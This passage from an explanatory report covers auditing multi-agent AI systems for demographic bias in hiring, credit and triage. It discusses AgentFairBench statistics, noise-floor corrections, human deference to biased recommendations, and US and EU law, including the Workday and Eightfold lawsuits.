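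Li and colleagues cite Borah and Mihalcea among the sources of an unverified assumption that diverse perspectives naturally counteract bias. But Borah and Mihalcea's experiment gives that assumption little support. The agents had different names and sexes, and their discussions still made the assignments more stereotyped.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a team's purpose. Doing so would require two teams with the same models, files and number of calls, one told to reach agreement and the other to look for unequal treatment. It would also require a single model with the second team's instructions and the same amount of computation. Researchers could then swap the names on the files and measure how much the decisions changed. Comparing the two teams would show whether looking for unequal treatment reduced that difference, and comparing the second team with the single model would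 show whether a team was needed.

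## Auditing a whole system and who is legally answerable

An agent team can fail a fairness test that each of its members passes. Suppose a screener, a reviewer and a manager agent handle applications for a bookkeeping job in turn, and each lets through 50% of the men and 46% of the women who reach it. Each agent's selection-rate ratio is 0.92, above the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. But only 12.5% of the men and 9.7% of the women get past all three, so the team's ratio is 0.78, below the threshold.

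The agents in this example don't even influence one another. In a real team, the manager agent reads the screener's reasons, so testing the manager on files alone doesn't show how it treats files that come with the screener's verdict. Separate tests can also overstate the system's bias, because two agents with opposite biases may partly offset each other. An auditor therefore has to test the assembled system.

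### An audit, step by step

1. Define the system. It includes everything between the arrival of a file and the decision: the models and prompts, the documents the agents retrieve, the cutoff, and any person who approves the result. If the team remembers past cases, the auditor resets its memory before each run. Otherwise the decision on one version of a file could affect the decision on the next.
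2. Prepare matched files that differ only in the demographic signal. Most should describe borderline candidates. In AgentFairBench, the test by Morla and colleagues, the main model advanced 99.3% of the clearly strong candidates, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the clearly weak ones, so a name could hardly change the outcome except in the middle group.
3. Run the whole team on every version several times, in random order, to measure the noise floor.
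4. Compare the final decisions. Selection rates show how many people a gap affects, and the share of matched files with different outcomes shows how often the signal matters, including when changes in opposite directions cancel out.
5. Run the members alone on the same files, with the same instructions about giving reasons, to see how much the team changes the gap. A simple vote on their separate answers shows how much of the change comes from combining opinions. A further run, in which each agent reconsiders without seeing the others' answers, shows how much comes from having a second attempt.
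6. Keep the intermediate records, meaning every agent's input and output in order. They show where a gap first appears. They also allow a replay, in which the auditor changes the demographic signal entering one agent, holds everything else constant and runs that agent again.

The agents' written reasons are no substitute for the replay, because they can leave out the signal that changed the decision.

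Morla and colleagues recommend using at least 36 profiles and running each demographic version of a profile three times. In their simulations, this was enough to detect a shift of half a noise standard deviation in one group's scores about 97% of the time. With six demographic versions, the audit requires 648 team decisions. If a team has five agents that each answer three times before a final synthesis, each decision takes 16 model calls, for a total of 10,368. Morla and colleagues paid $2.20 for 1,080 calls to a small commercial model. At that price the audit would cost about $21, though a debate's longer prompts would raise the cost. Detecting smaller gaps takes more profiles, such as the estimated 300 patients for the triage gap.

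Matched files can't reveal a gap that comes from unequal use of résumé-writing tools, so an employer also needs the selection rates of its actual applicants. Pooling those rates can hide a gap if, for instance, a tool favours men for warehouse jobs and women for office jobs. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research in which a hiring tool could pass an aggregate bias audit while systematically screening out some groups.

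### Six names and a noise floor

AgentFairBench gives each invented profile six names, suggesting a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The simplest measure of bias is the spread between the highest and lowest of the six scores. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues found that this spread was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs of the same file, and they took this for substantial bias.

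Almost all of it was an artefact. Six random numbers usually lie further apart than two do. If F(x) is the chance that a score is at or below x, the expected range of k scores is

E[range] = ∫ [1 − F(x)ᵏ − (1 − F(x))ᵏ] dx

The expression in brackets is the chance that x lies between the lowest and highest of the k scores. With normally distributed noise, the expected range is 1.13 standard deviations for two scores and 2.53 for six.

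Suppose a model's score for the same file varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, two runs differ by 4.5 points, and the highest and lowest of six runs differ by 10.1. If the six runs use six different names that have no effect on the score, the spread across names is still 2.25 times the two-run difference, the supposed noise floor. The same problem affects decisions. If a model accepts 10% of files at random, its decisions on two identical files differ 18% of the time, but its decisions on six identical files are not all the same 47% of the time.

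The remedy is to compare the spread across six names with the spread that the model's ordinary noise would produce in six draws. With this comparison, 22 of 40 sets of results moved from above this noise floor to at or below it. In the ten that stayed above, the model hardly varied between runs, so the floor was close to zero and the ratio of spread to floor was unreliable.

Score differences between groups can be no larger than noise and still follow a consistent pattern, such as one group scoring a point lower on nearly every profile. To test for this, Morla and colleagues shuffled the six group labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the groups' average scores differed at least as much as they had with the true labels.

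One study collected 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and triage from four models: Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, all from one company, and Llama 3.1 8B. Four of the 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt showed a consistent difference between groups after correction for multiple tests. All four concerned hiring, and White men's names scored lowest in each. The differences were small. The standard deviation of the group effects was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise, and the highest and lowest group averages were 1.44 to 2.67 points apart on a 100-point scale.

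The direction fits the recent lean towards women and minorities, but the evidence for it is weak. Each group had only five names. In a near-significant fifth case, Black men's names scored lowest and the groups' averages were 4.54 points apart. Morla and colleagues say the direction is the claim they would most expect a replication to overturn. They found no group difference in lending or triage, which is reasonable evidence against a large effect but little evidence against a moderate one.

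AgentFairBench also includes a "panel" condition, in which a single model, in one call, plays an advocate and a skeptical reviewer who discuss the case and reach a consensus. Bias did not rise steadily from the direct question to the more elaborate prompts, but no agent in the panel reads another's answer, so this result can't show how a team of separate agents would behave.

### How far people correct a biased recommendation

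Employers often rely on human review to catch software's mistakes. An experiment by Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues, which the University of Washington reported in November 2025, tested this safeguard. They asked 528 online participants to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Each participant saw five résumés and picked three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified men, two of them White and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to disguise the study's purpose.

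Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were moderately biased, they favoured whichever group the AI favoured. When the AI recommended candidates of only one race, participants followed it about 90% of the time.

At that rate, human review would remove little of a team's bias. If a team's recommendations favoured one group by 10 points, and reviewers followed nine in ten of them and decided the rest without favouring either group, the gap would still be 9 points. Bias fell by only 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious prejudice.

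The experiment may overstate how readily a professional recruiter would defer to the AI. The participants came from a survey platform and would never work with the people they chose. The researchers also wrote the recommendations to control the bias. Since four of the candidates were equally good, following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. Employers face the same situation, though, with applicants near a cutoff. An auditor could measure the effect at a particular company by giving its reviewers matched files with the agents' actual recommendations attached.

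### Unequal outcomes under American employment law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of their group, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that excludes more of one group than another. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in 1971 without requiring proof of intent. Under the 1991 amendments, the applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

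The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign rather than proof of discrimination. The rule ignores sampling error. In one of the 34 AgentFairBench combinations, Sonnet advanced White men's names 50.0% of the time and Black women's 64.6%, a ratio of 0.77. Each group had 48 decisions, from two runs of 24 profiles, so Sonnet advanced White men's names 24 times and Black women's 31 times. If it had advanced a White man's name one more time, the ratio would have been 0.81.

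The federal government now rejects much of this framework. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June 9 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent. On this view, an employer only has to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and applicants must prove that the practice itself caused the disparity.

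Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's July 2026 agenda projected a final rule in November and an effective date in January 2027.

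Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the change has made some employers unsure whether to keep testing for disparate impact. Tests with matched files remain relevant even under the government's narrower view. If changing only the name changes the decision, the system is treating people differently because of a signal of race or sex. That is closer to disparate treatment than a difference in overall selection rates is. Courts have not settled how to apply the idea of intent to a language model.

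The opinion matters more for remedies, because the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral measure to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That reasoning would make it hard to defend a bonus for variety, the most effective remedy in the repeated hiring game. Removing names before the first agent reads a file is probably safer, because its purpose is to treat identical applications alike.

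The requirement to identify a particular practice is also hard to meet with a whole-system audit, which can show that a team produces a gap without showing which agent caused it. Under an exception in the 1991 law, a court may treat the whole decision-making process as one practice if an applicant can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A debate in which every agent revises after reading the others would be a plausible candidate for this exception, and a chain with a saved verdict at each step would be a weaker one.

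### Credit after July 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, implemented by Regulation B, prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and other characteristics. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21. The rule removes the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

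Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, which advises them to keep checking for proxy discrimination. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, so a mortgage team that denied more applications from minority neighbourhoods, as Llama did in Agarwal and colleagues' audit, could still lead to a federal disparate-impact claim. The federal risk would be much lower for a team that scored small-business loans.

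According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued to challenge the rule on May 27, 2026, arguing that the bureau had exceeded its authority.

### City, state and European rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of automated hiring tools and publication of the selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day and reports that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found fault with enforcement. Morla and colleagues observe that such audits don't currently examine whether an agent asks for more evidence about some groups than others. They tested this and found no group difference, but their agents only said they wanted information and never received any.

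Connecticut law has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 1, 2026, according to Mills. Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, or from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. California's civil rights regulations have required employers since October 2025 to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which should preserve some of the intermediate records an auditor needs.

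Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage among its high-risk uses. The Act's duties for such systems include technical documentation and automatic logs, but they do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

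### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI hiring bias concerns Workday, which makes personnel software used by more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. According to Sellers, he alleges that companies using Workday rejected him for more than 100 positions, often within minutes. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only job qualifications. No court has found that its tools are biased.

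On May 16, 2025, the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed applicants over 40 to join an age-discrimination claim against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin held that the federal age-discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

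The most important ruling on vendors came on June 22, 2026. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Lin let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent should depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin rejected this, relying on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes such an agent answerable for its "own engagement in FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf".

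Lin also allowed a disability claim that the software can penalize signs of illness, such as medical leave. Sellers adds gaps in employment history to these alleged signs, and the fourteen-month gap in the bookkeeping example would be one. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that treated Workday as an employer, because the applicants had not asked permission to add either. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true.

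Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's description of its technology in filings of November 10. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built the tools and trained them on different data, and each customer enables and configures them. From this description, they appear to be separate matching and search tools rather than agents that debate, so the case is evidence about legal responsibility, not bias amplification.

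Workday wants the court to break up the group bringing age claims and refuse a wider class action. It says that employers make the decisions, and that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the tools and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence of fairness, because people who join such a lawsuit have usually been rejected, whichever tools the employer used. A useful comparison would need selection rates for all applicants. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

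The case also shows how hard it can be for outsiders to obtain an audit. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood write in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. The applicants' expert did not analyze age because, according to Workday, the data they received did not include ages. A matched-file audit could be done without real applicants' ages but would require access to the system as each employer had configured it.

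Public data may become scarcer too. Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein report in *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* that in July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the demographic reports that large private employers have filed for decades, along with related record-keeping duties.

### Kistler v. Eightfold

A second case concerns what applicants can find out about their own scores. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another maker of hiring software, in January 2026. According to *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, they allege that it secretly gave applicants "likelihood of success" scores from 0 to 5 and compiled dossiers on them. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) adds that Eightfold allegedly took data from online sources, including social media profiles. According to Akin Gump's *AI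 Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the system also allegedly gave applicants labels such as "team player" and "introvert" before anyone had read their applications.

The applicants argue that these scores and dossiers are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law that lets people see and dispute their credit records. They do not claim that the scores were biased. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's argument that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency.

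The outcome could matter for agent teams, where one agent may pass another an assessment of an applicant that contains mistakes, such as the invented credit problems in the mortgage audit. The applicant could dispute that assessment if it counted as a consumer report, but otherwise may never learn that it exists.

### Three suppliers, one decision

Suppose, in the bookkeeping example, a software vendor supplies the screener, the company that made the underlying model runs the reviewer, and the employer built the manager agent. A rejected applicant wants to know which of these companies to sue.

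The employer is most likely to be legally answerable, since it uses the system to make its own hiring decisions. Sellers reports that employment lawyers and the EEOC hold employers responsible for checking the tools they buy. In Connecticut, an employer could not defend itself by blaming the AI.

The vendor's liability is less certain. The June ruling in Mobley supports direct liability under California law if the vendor itself screens applicants on an employer's behalf, but Workday still maintains that it "made none of the decisions" at issue. It also matters whether customers can change the settings, because an employer that sets a stricter cutoff may create a gap that the vendor's own tests would never have shown.

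Neither case has a separate model maker among the defendants. If courts applied the reasoning of the June ruling, a model maker's liability would probably depend on what it did. A company that only licenses a general model is less involved in the hiring decision than one that runs an agent to evaluate applicants. The EU's AI Act places most duties for high-risk systems on the "provider" that develops a system or markets it under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer" that uses it. A company that combines three suppliers' agents into a hiring system and markets it under its own name could therefore become the provider of the whole system.

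Proving who caused the gap may be harder than naming a defendant. Each of the three companies could show that its own agent had a ratio of 0.92. An applicant could ask the court to treat the team as one practice, but good intermediate records would weaken that request by making the agents easier to separate.

Replaying the case with one agent changed at a time might not show how to divide the blame either. When Wu and colleagues biased all three Gemini agents in their pipeline, almost half of the joint effect came from the combination rather than from any single agent. A contract could settle in advance which company pays for that part, and could give the employer the right to test the assembled system and see every agent's records. Without that right, the employer might be held liable for a gap in outcomes that it could not measure.
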